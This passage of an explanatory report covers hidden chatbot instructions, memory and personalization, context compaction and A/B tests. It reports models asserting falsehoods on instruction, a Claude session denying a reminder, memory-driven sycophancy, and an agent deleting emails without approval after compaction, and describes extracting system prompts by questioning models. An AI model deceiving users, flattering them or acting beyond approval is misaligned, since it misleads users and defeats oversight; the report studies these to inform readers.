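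Fitzgerald wanted Anthropic to suspend the reminder and to keep any such safeguard invisible. He was right that watching the instructions arrive was unpleasant, but if they had been hidden, users would have seen the same change of tone with no way to find out why. Hiding them also conflicts with his proposal that Anthropic tell users clearly what changes and why. Anthropic tried an invisible safeguard in Fable 5 the following year and had to apologize for it.

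The reminder was still on Anthropic's published list on September 1, 2026. According to Codependent AI, a blog by a user and a Claude persona, the company softened it after protests in late 2025, and it still appeared in April 2026. The blog relies on unnamed reports, so this is thin evidence. A small change in the published prompt also suggests a softening. By April 2026, the passage on mental health included a sentence, missing from the posted copies of the reminder, that reasonable disagreement with Claude should not count as detachment from reality. Without the current text of the reminder, outsiders can't tell how much else Anthropic changed.

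### Asking the chatbot

Users often try to learn hidden instructions by asking the model for them. This can work because the instructions are in the context and the model can copy them. In July 2025, Willison described getting the prompt for ChatGPT's study mode this way (*46 posts tagged “system-prompts”*). Several approaches gave him the same result, which is fairly good evidence that the text was real.

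A shorter or vaguer answer is much weaker evidence. In 2026 one user sent Claude Opus 4.7 the question "How are you?" with its letters reversed. In its displayed thinking, Claude mentioned that an ethics reminder seemed to have triggered automatically, but when the user asked about the reminder, Claude denied that there was one. The same happened in a second session. After the user showed it a screenshot of its thinking, Claude talked about its instructions, then suggested that it had made them up. The chat later ended abruptly, and the user's further tests went to Sonnet 4, an older model.

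Claude's denial was wrong in one respect, because Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 4.7 lists an ethics reminder. But the listing also weakens the case that Claude received one, since Claude could have repeated the name from its context. The user admitted that asking the same question repeatedly can produce a consistent but invented answer. The user also tried asking about a reminder that doesn't exist, which would have been a good control, but by then the account was being switched to Sonnet 4.

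The denial has several possible explanations. Claude may have invented the reminder in its thinking and then correctly denied receiving one. It may have received an instruction not to discuss the reminder. Or the software may have attached the reminder to one message and removed it before the next, so Claude no longer had the text when the user asked. An outsider who sees only the conversation can't tell which explanation is correct.

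Models may also follow instructions to give false answers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than other recent Claude models when a system prompt tells it to assert something it knows to be false. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model. A model's denial that it received a reminder is therefore not proof, though this finding is not evidence that Anthropic tells Claude to lie about reminders.

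Leading questions make a chatbot's answers about its own prompt less reliable. In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version of Grok at the time, for its system prompt, and it refused. The user then asked whether the prompt contained instructions not to reveal it, and Grok answered "Yes." Willison first reported this as a deliberate restriction, then added that it might be a display bug. Grok may also have been finding the ordinary Grok 4 prompt on the web and presenting it as its own.

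Odd behavior is weak evidence of a hidden instruction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in Fortune in May about Claude telling users to go to sleep. Either a reminder about wellbeing or a habit from training could cause this.

### The hidden date in GPT-5

A question is better evidence of hidden text if its answer can be checked and the model could not have guessed it. On August 15, 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, without a system prompt or tools, and it answered correctly. A model's weights can't contain today's date, so OpenAI must have added it to the context. When Willison supplied a system prompt telling GPT-5 to speak French, it gave the date in French, so it had received both his prompt and OpenAI's hidden text.

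Another user, Tommy Hughes, got GPT-5 to print what seemed to be the rest. It included a default level of detail of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison could not confirm this text, though similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity" setting, it answered about 3 out of 10. The matching number is some evidence that the text is real, but Willison's question had already supplied the unusual word "oververbosity".

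If the leaked text is accurate, OpenAI could make every developer's replies longer by changing the 3 to a 5, without changing the snapshot or the developer's instructions. There is no sign that it did so. Sanders later said that OpenAI does not change a model's behavior over time in the API, which would rule this out, but developers can't check that by reading the prompt. Willison wanted OpenAI to document the hidden text so that he could know everything the model received.

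### What users can see, ask for or infer

| Text | What users can see | What else they can try |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions in the Claude apps | Usually nothing | Ask in several new chats; compare leaked copies |
| Tool definitions that a developer writes | All of them, but only for the developer | Users of the developer's product can ask the chatbot |
| Claude Code's instructions | Hidden in normal use | Read copies extracted from the software |
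| Claude's reminders | Six names, and one stated purpose | Look for repeated text in displayed thinking |
| Hidden text in OpenAI's API | Nothing, as of August 2025 | Ask for a checkable fact, such as the date |

Claude Code is easier to inspect than a web app because it runs on the user's computer. *Explore the context window*, Anthropic's guide to what Claude Code loads, marks the system prompt as hidden, with the note "You never see it." But PiebaldAI, an outside project, publishes Claude Code's prompts and tool descriptions, along with a changelog for each release. Large parts of the prompt load only under certain settings, so this record does not show what a particular user received.

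Developers can sometimes detect hidden text from token counts, because each response from Anthropic's API includes the number of tokens the request used. If a developer sends 1,200 tokens and the API reports 1,500, something has probably added about 300. The developer doesn't know what the extra text was, and a provider might leave its own additions out of the count.

Displayed thinking, which revealed the long-conversation reminder, is becoming a less reliable source. bcherny, an engineer on the Claude Code team, explained that a setting introduced in February 2026 hides Claude's thinking from the screen because most people don't look at it and hiding it makes replies faster. Users can turn the display back on, but those who don't know about the setting won't see a reminder that Claude repeats in its thinking.

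## Memory and personalization

Providers can also add notes about the user to a conversation. Unlike tool definitions, these notes differ between accounts, so two people who ask the same model the same question under the same published prompt can get different replies.

Assistants carry information between chats in several ways:

- *Saved facts* are short entries such as "is vegetarian", which the model stores on request or on its own initiative.
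- A *profile* is a summary of the user that a model writes from past chats and keeps revising.
- *Search over old chats* finds relevant passages when a new message seems to need them.
- *Style settings* are choices that the user makes in a menu. ChatGPT's include a base tone, warmth and emoji use.

### From a remark to the next chat

Suppose a user writes to ChatGPT, "My daughter can't have peanuts. What can I put in her lunchbox?" In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how ChatGPT saves such remarks, using chat records that 80 people had requested from OpenAI and donated. The lunchbox example is invented, but its first two steps follow their account.

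1. The model sends a sentence such as "User's daughter is allergic to peanuts" to a tool named bio.
2. The software stores the sentence and confirms that it has updated the memory.
3. On Wednesday the user opens a new chat, and the software puts the stored sentences into the context. Leaked prompts suggest that assistants usually do this at the start of a conversation, according to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*.
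4. The user asks what to make with leftover rice. Besides the question and the system prompt, the model receives something like this:

```
Known about the user:
- Daughter is allergic to peanuts.
- Likes Thai food.
```

The model may now suggest a Thai fried rice without peanuts, although the user didn't ask for Thai food or for a dish without peanuts. Another user who types the same question could get a recipe with peanut sauce.

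The stored sentence can also differ from what the user wrote. For example, a chatbot might record that a user's daughter is allergic to peanuts when in fact her school bans them. Dash and colleagues judged that only 84% of the entries they studied came directly from what the user had said.

ChatGPT evidently saves most of these entries without being asked. Dash and colleagues found 2,050 entries, of which only 4% followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 4.6% of 7,051 updates. A search for set phrases misses some requests, such as "call me Sam from now on", so the true share in the first study may be a little higher.

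### What users can view, edit and switch off

The table draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in October 2026; Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*; and two Google help pages for Gemini. *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* covers saved facts. The other page, from about March 2026, covers Personal Intelligence, Google's name for Gemini's personalization features.

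| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, files, connected apps | Topics that Claude saves during chats; search over past chats on paid plans | Saved instructions, past chats, connected Google apps |
| What users can view | A summary; sources under some replies | A list of topics; links to past chats that Claude cites | Saved facts; a label on replies that use them |
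| What users can edit | The summary and saved memories | Each topic | Saved facts; for the rest, users delete chats or disconnect apps |
| Off switch | In settings | Pause (keeps the memory) or reset (deletes it) | In settings, or for a single chat |
| Private chat | Temporary chat, with or without existing memories | Incognito chat, which adds nothing to memory | Temporary chat, which saves no activity to the account |

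The defaults matter because many people never open these menus. Claude's memory is on by default for individual users and off for organizations on Team and Enterprise plans. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* reports that Gemini uses past chats by default, even for people who answer "Not now" when Google offers them Personal Intelligence.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details and that the sources under a reply may not show every factor that shaped the reply, but Anthropic says that its list contains everything Claude remembers.

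Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested such lists in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, mentioned the attributes in chats with five assistants, and compared each assistant's visible memory with its answers to specific questions. ChatGPT's visible memory contained about 40% of the attributes, but its answers revealed about 71%. Claude's visible memory and answers each contained about 25%, which supports Anthropic's statement. Gemini's visible memory contained none of the attributes, but its answers revealed about 30%.

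### The user's data and the provider's rules

A chatbot's replies can change because the data it stores about the user has changed. For example, if a user takes up running and the model saves a note about it, a later question about breakfast might get an answer about carbohydrates. No public changelog could or should record this, since the note is private. Any record should be visible only to the user, and OpenAI offers a version history of saved memories on some plans.

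A reply can also change because the provider changes the rules for writing, selecting or using memories. Such a change can affect every user with memory switched on, and the provider could log it in a sentence or two without revealing anything about individual users.

Anthropic changed Claude's memory in 2026. The older memory was a summary, focused on work, that the software rewrote every 24 hours. The newer one consists of separate topics that Claude saves during the chat, and it also covers people and places in the user's life. When a user deleted a chat, the older system removed its contents from the summary, but under the new system the related entries stay until the user deletes them separately. Someone who relied on the old rule could delete a chat about a divorce and find Claude still taking the divorce into account a month later. Anthropic's help article explains both systems, so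 a careful reader can find this difference, but the article doesn't list it as a change.

OpenAI changed how temporary chats use memory. It wrote in an earlier post, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, that temporary chats "won't use memory". Users now have to select "Unpersonalized" before the chat starts to be sure of that. OpenAI's Model Release Notes from mid-May 2025 to August 2026 have no entry on how ChatGPT writes or retrieves memories, though the company has announced new memory features elsewhere.

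The rule for selecting memories can matter as much as their content. One common method turns each memory and the new message into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, and compares them by *cosine similarity*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, and texts on related subjects tend to score closer to 1. The software passes on only the memories that score above a threshold. Pulipaka and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.6 and measured three kinds of failure:

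| Failure | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant memories distort the reply | 50% | 0% |
| The model defers to the user's stored beliefs | 88% | 14% |
| The model fails to use a helpful memory fully | 20% | 97% |

At the higher setting the assistant would seem to have forgotten almost everything, even though the user's list of memories was intact.

The instruction on how to use memories also affects which replies people prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared replies written with and without memory. Under an ordinary instruction, they preferred the reply with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When the instruction called for aggressive personalization, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. A provider that rewrote this instruction to make its assistant feel more personal could make it less popular.

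### Memory and agreement

The most realistic study of memory and sycophancy, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), used people's own conversations. For two weeks, 38 US college students used the study's chatbot whenever they would normally have used another one, sending an average of 90 messages each. A model then condensed each student's chats into a memory profile.

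Next they asked five models for advice on 10 personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The conflicts came from a Reddit forum, where readers had decided in each case that the person asking was at fault. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's past chats | Change with the memory profile |
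|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full chats it came from, so information about the user can't be the whole explanation. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts in the profile. Some of the increase may have nothing to do with the user, because Gemini's rate still rose by 9 points and Llama's by 15 when the researchers supplied unrelated conversations instead.

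The researchers built a simple memory system for the study because companies don't offer the memory of their consumer apps through the API. The study used only 10 scenarios, and all the participants were students.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, isolated the step in which software writes the memory. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked a model a multiple-choice question on the same subject. The model received either the full earlier chat or the notes that one of three commercial memory products (Zep, MemOS and Mem0) had made from it. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without context but gets wrong, in the way the user did, once it has the chat or the notes. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

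| What the model received | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Full earlier chat | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes by Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes by MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes by Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

Bensal and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to omissions in the notes. When a user states a belief and the assistant objects, Mem0 tends to record the belief without the objection. When the researchers replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of similar length that covered both sides, the rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. A provider could therefore make its assistant much more or less agreeable by changing how the assistant's memories are written, without changing the model.

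These conversations were synthetic and each contained a misconception, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. Memory also helped when the user had been right. On moral questions the model had first got wrong, correct notes led it to the right answer most of the time. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern with another model, GPT-4o mini, whose sycophancy rate on questions of objective fact was 37% with the full dialogue and 47% with Mem0.

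PersistBench found that the median model among 18 failed about 98% of the tests for deferring to user beliefs stored in memory. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that provoke this failure, so the figure does not measure how often it happens in ordinary use. A model also failed a test if any one of three replies was bad. If the replies were independent, a model that gave a bad reply 72% of the time would fail about 98% of the tests.

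When OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update in May 2025, it had seen memory worsen sycophancy only in some cases. Later studies make a broad effect more plausible because they found it in models from several companies. However, none of them measured sycophancy with ChatGPT's own memory, so they don't show how common the effect is there. OpenAI could measure this by comparing replies with memory on and off across many accounts. The GPT-5.1 result also suggests that memory's effect may differ between models, so a model update could change how much a person's stored notes influence replies, even if the notes stay the same.

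### Accuracy, bias and refusals

A profile can also change answers that should not depend on the user. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, which asks what a person in a short story is most likely to feel. They removed questions whose answers might reasonably vary with a person's background, then added profiles of users who were either privileged or disadvantaged in wealth, family and connections.

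Accuracy changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models, usually for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% with a privileged user's profile and 77.4% with a disadvantaged user's. The gap between the two profiles is troubling, but adding even the privileged one lowered the score by about four times as much. GPT-OSS 20B, however, improved by about six points with either profile. These are older models, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

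Factual answers can become less accurate in the same way. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) argues that these errors occur because details about the user bias the model toward false answers that suit that person, not because the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

Personal details in a chatbot's context can also change how often it refuses requests. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), adding a short biography made most models refuse harmful tasks more often, especially if the biography mentioned a mental health condition. The effect was unreliable when the request included a *jailbreak*, wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek 3.2, for example, refused no jailbroken requests, with or without the biography. When a chatbot becomes more cautious, a user may suspect a stricter classifier when the cause is a remark about depression saved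 from an earlier conversation.

### Testing with memory on and off

A user can check whether memory is responsible for a change by sending the same prompts with and without it. In ChatGPT, ordinary test chats can become material for memory, so 20 questions about leftover rice may add a strong interest in rice to the user's profile. Temporary chats avoid this because they don't create or update memories.

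1. Save a dated copy of the memory summary. Copy any custom instructions somewhere safe and clear them, because an unpersonalized chat leaves them out too.
2. Choose a few prompts with a result that is easy to count. One could describe a quarrel and end with "Was I wrong?", so that the user can count the replies that suggest any fault.
3. Send each prompt about 20 times in temporary chats that use memory and 20 times in unpersonalized ones. Start a new chat every time, alternate between the two kinds, and keep the model and reasoning effort the same.
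4. Repeat the prompts in ordinary chats with memory on, then with it off. Leave the "off" runs until last, because OpenAI schedules what it has remembered from past chats for deletion when a user turns off the setting for chat history.

The repetitions are necessary because replies vary anyway. If n is the number of replies of each kind, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares that show the feature, a rough test is:

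z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Chance alone produces a z above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time. Suppose 70% of replies with memory take the user's side, and 30% of replies without it do. With 10 replies of each kind, z is 1.95, which is borderline, but with 20 of each it is 2.8, which is fairly strong evidence. Someone who counts many features should expect an occasional false alarm.

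Users can also check whether turning memory off worked by asking, in a separate chat, about something the assistant could know only from memory, such as a pet's name. In tests by Jarin and colleagues, specific questions still got 26.7% of the answers from ChatGPT after the researchers had deleted everything, compared with 0.6% from Claude and none from Gemini. Slow deletion may explain part of this, since OpenAI warns that changes take time to spread through its systems.

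For Claude users, "Pause memory" is the better choice for the comparison, because a reset is permanent. The pet question is also worth trying in an incognito chat, since Anthropic promises only that such chats add nothing to memory, not that Claude ignores existing memories. In Gemini, the user has to turn off Personal Intelligence before the first message, because Gemini can still use earlier parts of the same chat. Gemini's "Try without personalization" option is convenient but rewrites only one reply at a time.

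If replies differ with memory on and off, memory affects them, but the difference doesn't show whether the user's data or the provider's rules changed. To find out, the user needs an earlier run of the same test and the saved copy of the memory. If only the replies with memory have changed, and the visible memory is the same as before, the provider has probably changed its rules, though a change in notes that the user can't see would look the same. If the replies without memory have also changed, at least part of the cause is something other than memory.

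## Dropped and summarized messages in long conversations

A chatbot's behavior can also change partway through a conversation because the conversation has become long. A language model retains nothing between messages, so the software sends it the conversation again for every reply. The model can take in only a limited number of tokens, called its *context window*, and once a chat exceeds that limit, the software has to leave some of it out. The full chat usually stays on the screen, so a user can still read an instruction that the model no longer receives.

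### How many exchanges fit

The conversation gets only part of the window. OpenAI's *Pricing* explains in a footnote that ChatGPT's window also has to hold system instructions, tools, memories, reasoning and the reply, and that the room for user input may change dynamically. The number of past exchanges that fit is roughly:

n = (L − P − M − R) / e

L is the limit, P the system prompt and tool definitions, M the memory, R the space reserved for the reply, and e the average length of an exchange (one message and its answer). Here is an invented example, in tokens:

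| | Before | After an edit to the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| System prompt and tools | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| Memory | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reserved for the reply | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Left for the conversation | 24,000 | 21,600 |
| Exchanges of 600 tokens that fit | 40 | 36 |

The provider has added 2,400 tokens of tool definitions, perhaps for a calendar feature that this user never opens, and the assistant now loses earlier messages four exchanges sooner. The rules for handling old messages have not changed, so even a complete log of those rules would not explain the difference.

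A new model can have the same effect if it splits text into more tokens. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 produces about 30% more tokens than its predecessor for the same text. In the example, each exchange would grow from 600 tokens to 780, and only 30 exchanges would fit. But in the Claude apps, Sonnet 5 has twice the context window of Sonnet 4.6, so users there gained room overall.

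### What the software leaves out

The simplest method is *truncation*, which cuts the oldest messages. Unfortunately, people tend to state the task and its rules at the start.

Software can also clear old tool results, which are often much longer than the conversation. Anthropic's *Context editing* includes a sample configuration for developers that starts clearing at 30,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. After clearing, an assistant might still have its earlier message saying that it read a report, but no longer have the report's figures.

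The model's earlier reasoning can also be dropped, and a bug in Claude Code once discarded it. By default, Anthropic keeps all earlier reasoning for recent models, but only reasoning from the last turn for Haiku 4.5 and older Opus and Sonnet models. Switching models can therefore change how much earlier reasoning is available.

With *retrieval*, the software stores the material elsewhere and loads only the passages that seem relevant, as Claude does with large projects. This works better for facts than for instructions. A question about tomorrow's dinner has little in common with "Always give weights in grams", so a search may well miss that instruction.

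### Compaction step by step

Compaction replaces old messages with a summary. Suppose a long chat about family meals began with the instruction "Ask me before you add anything to my shopping list, even if I've approved the recipe." The steps below follow Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers who use the Claude API.

1. The software counts the tokens in each request. By default, it acts when there are more than 150,000.
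2. It asks the model for a summary. The default prompt requests anything helpful for continuing the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but does not mention the user's rules.
3. The model writes something like this invented summary:

```
Planning a week of family dinners. Monday to Thursday are settled.
User likes to review the shopping list.
Next step: add the ingredients for Friday's pad thai.
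```

4. From then on, the software sends the summary in place of everything before it.

The summary is accurate but incomplete. It has changed "ask me before" to "likes to review", so the assistant may now add the ingredients and offer the list for review afterwards. The next compaction starts from this summary and may lose the preference altogether.

A provider can change what is kept from a long conversation by editing the summary prompt, changing the threshold for summarizing or using a cheaper model to write the summary. Developers using Anthropic's API can replace the default prompt, and since September 2026 they have also been able to keep recent turns word for word. They can read the summary to check whether a rule is still there. OpenAI's API instead returns an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so developers can only test whether a rule has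 been lost.

### What users can find out

OpenAI's pages list different context window sizes for ChatGPT. In June 2026, OpenAI's help article on GPT-5.5 listed 16,000 tokens for free users of the Instant model, while the pricing page listed 27,000. For the Thinking model, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* listed 196,000 tokens, while the GPT-5.5 article listed 256,000. The September figures below come from AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026), which took them from OpenAI's pricing pages.

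| Plan and type of model | Help article, June 2026 | Pricing pages, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Instant | 16,000 | 27,000 |
| Plus, Instant | 32,000 | 54,000 |
| Pro, Instant | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Plus, reasoning | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| Pro, reasoning | 400,000 | 400,000 |

The Free and Plus figures differ by the same ratio, so the pages may use two ways of counting the same limit, though that wouldn't explain why the Pro figures match. A Plus subscriber can't tell from the figures whether ChatGPT began to retain more of a chat over the summer. By December 4, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the later version of the help article, no longer listed context windows and did not explain what happens to messages that don't fit.

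The size of the context window also depends on which model answers. In June, users got the larger window only if they had manually selected Thinking. According to the help article's figures, if a Plus subscriber with a 100,000-token chat had switched from Thinking to Instant, the model would have had access to less than a third of the chat, although the same messages would still have been on the screen.

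AI Toolbox reports that ChatGPT usually drops the oldest messages silently, sometimes ends the chat with a notice that it has reached its maximum length, and never shows how full the context window is. The company makes a browser extension with a context meter, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem. But a user's request on OpenAI's forum, *Add a Conversation Capacity Gauge and Custom Warning Threshold*, is consistent with its report.

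According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, as of late November 2026, current models such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have a context window of a million tokens in ordinary chats, and several older ones have 500,000. Claude automatically summarizes earlier messages as a chat nears the limit, but only if the user has turned on code execution, a setting few people would connect with memory. The user may see a notice that Claude is "organizing its thoughts", but the notice doesn't show what the summary left out. The limits also differ by product, with Opus 4.6 having 500,000 tokens in chat and 200,000 in Claude Cowork.

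Subchoice, a site that compares subscriptions, listed a limit of up to a million tokens for Gemini on the Google AI Pro plan in April 2026. That figure is secondhand and eight months old, and users can't tell from a limit alone whether Gemini drops or summarizes text beyond it.

Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* describes a university chatbot that gives clearer notice. Users choose the threshold for summarizing and can have the software gray out every summarized message, so they can see which parts of the chat the model no longer receives in full.

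Release notes are even vaguer. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 Thinking had "improved context window management that supports its ability to think for longer." This could mean a larger window, better summaries, earlier clearing of old text, or more space reserved for reasoning and less for the conversation.

### What compaction loses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when a scripted message asked it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

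Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the instruction. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), so the missing instruction was probably the main cause of the deletions. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 but did not fully restore the earlier behavior.

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues placed standing instructions in conversations of about 100,000 tokens and found that the summarizing methods kept 17% of them on average. Keeping just the five latest turns preserved none. The test was harsh, because each instruction normally appeared once, at the beginning, and the researchers built many of the conversations by joining unrelated ones. Most of the models were also fairly small. But for instructions that occurred naturally in programming tasks, the best method kept only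 28.6%.

The same researchers found a fairly simple remedy, a separate program that collects the user's standing instructions and attaches them to the summary. This raised retention above 90% in all three types of conversation they built.

Larger models lose rules too, and ordinary tests can miss the loss. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth. Two models with million-token windows still scored about the same on the study's tasks whether compaction came early or late. The agents could check their progress by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

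The rebuilding test used only two programs, and a language model judged which rules were missing, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Real coding sessions showed a similar pattern, with compaction dropping instructions on how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A provider that tested a new summary prompt only by checking whether agents finished their tasks could make its assistant worse at following these instructions without noticing.

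How much compaction affects an agent's work depends on the model. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on replicating research papers when Salle and colleagues compacted its context at 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 when they waited until 260,000. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found larger losses on tasks that an agent reliably solved with its full context. When compaction cut the context to 10% of its length, the agent succeeded between 46.0% and 68.5% of the time, depending on which model did the compacting.

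### Long chats with nothing missing

Sending every message does not solve the problem, because models reason less well as their input grows. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats this as a reason to compact before the window is full. A provider has to weigh losing old messages against having the model use all the messages less well.

Models can perform worse in a conversation well before it is long enough for messages to be dropped or summarized. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on tasks that simulated users either specified completely in one message or revealed over several. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information came in stages. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then rely on it too heavily.

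Most of the decline was in consistency. The study separates *aptitude*, how well a model does in its best runs, from *unreliability*, the gap between its best and worst runs. According to *SeDT* (2026), a later paper that restates the results, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Changes of that size would lower a model's best-run score from 90 to about 76 and its worst-run score from 65 to about 23. A user could have one long chat that goes well and another that goes terribly with the same model on the same day.

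Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation for the drop. They argue that the models remain capable but misjudge what the user wants, and they report that a method for correcting this reduced the drop considerably. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) also found a drop in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. They gave 17 models clinical questions and presented the possible answers over several turns. Accuracy and the models' resistance to wrong suggestions fell by up to 30% on average. Models that had at first declined to choose often accepted a later suggestion, at nearly the same rate whether it was right or wrong.

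### Safeguards in long chats

OpenAI acknowledged a related danger in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

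OpenAI's explanation is about reliability, not missing text, but truncation could make the problem worse if the model no longer receives the message in which the person disclosed the danger.

Since then, OpenAI has introduced safety routing and trained GPT-5 Instant to recognize distress. On October 27, 2025, it extended the self-harm section of its Model Spec to cover signs of delusions and mania. These measures should help at any point in a chat, but the release notes on them include no results for long conversations, where OpenAI had found the weakness.

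### Planting a fact and a rule

If an assistant starts to ignore an instruction, the user can test whether the model still receives it. A change of tone alone does not show that the instruction was dropped, because injected text such as Anthropic's long-conversation reminder can also change the tone.

1. Turn memory off, or use a chat without it, so that the assistant can't save the planted text.
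2. Start with a fact that the model couldn't guess and a rule that rarely applies: "My locker number is 7319. Whenever I write 'recap', answer in exactly three lines."
3. Fill the chat with prepared text, in equal portions, that never mentions either one. A rule that applied to every reply would leave examples of itself in recent messages, and the model could copy those.
4. Write "recap". Then ask for the locker number, and finally for the exact wording of the rule. The order matters because the questions could remind the model of the rule.

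Repeat this in several new chats at each length.

| Locker number | Wording of the rule | "Recap" gets three lines | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Exact | Yes | The model has the message and follows it |
| Right | Exact | No | The model has the message but has become less reliable |
| Right | Vague or missing | No | A summary has replaced the message |
| Missing | Missing | No | The software has cut the message, or a summary omitted both parts |

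Asking only for the locker number is a poor test, because a summary may keep that fact but omit a rule. An assistant that can search the earlier chat may also recover text that is no longer in its context. Claude keeps the full history available for reference after summarizing, so a correct answer that follows a visible search shouldn't count as evidence that the text was still in context.

Two comparisons adapted from Wang and colleagues make the result more reliable. A chat of the same length without the rule shows how often the model writes three lines by chance. A second chat, with the rule repeated just before "recap", shows how well the model can follow the rule at that length. If the model succeeds after the reminder, that doesn't identify the cause, because a reminder can help in either case.

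Truncation should make the chatbot lose the fact at about the same conversation length every time, whereas less reliable recall makes failures gradually more common as the conversation grows. Someone who keeps the prepared text can therefore repeat the test after a suspected update. If the chatbot used to recall the locker number after 40 portions and now recalls it only up to 36, the space for conversation has probably shrunk, though the test can't show whether the provider lowered the limit, reserved more space for the reply or added tools.

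## Experiments shown to some users

Two people can ask a chatbot the same question in new chats, with memory off, and get responses from different versions of it because the provider has put one of them in an A/B test. Providers can run such tests on almost any of the changes described so far, from new weights to a reworded tool definition.

### How a test runs

OpenAI runs tests on Statsig, an experimentation platform it agreed to buy in September 2025. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) says the platform had already played a central role in how the company releases products. OpenAI's job notice *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation* adds that the teams behind ChatGPT, Codex and subscriptions rely on it. ChatGPT's tests therefore probably assign users much as Statsig's public documentation describes.

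Suppose a provider wants to try shorter answers. The settings might look like this invented example:

```
experiment:  short_answers
share:       2% of users
control:     usual system prompt
test:        usual system prompt + "Answer in under 100 words."
```

The steps below follow Statsig's *How Evaluation Works*.

1. The software generates a *salt*, a piece of text unique to this experiment.
2. It combines the salt with the user's ID and applies SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a very large number.
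3. It divides that number by 10,000 and keeps the remainder, which is just the last four digits. A number ending in 0057 puts the user in bucket 57.
4. The bucket determines whether the user is in the experiment. A similar calculation splits the participants between the control and test groups.
5. The software looks up the version for the user's group. Engineers call such a switch a *feature flag*, and it can select a model, a prompt, a reasoning setting or a new feature.

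The same ID and salt always give the same bucket, so the user gets the same version on a phone and a laptop. Each experiment has its own salt, so a user's bucket in one experiment is unrelated to their bucket in another. Companies can use an organization's ID instead of a person's. Everyone at that organization then gets the same version, and colleagues who compare their replies find no difference.

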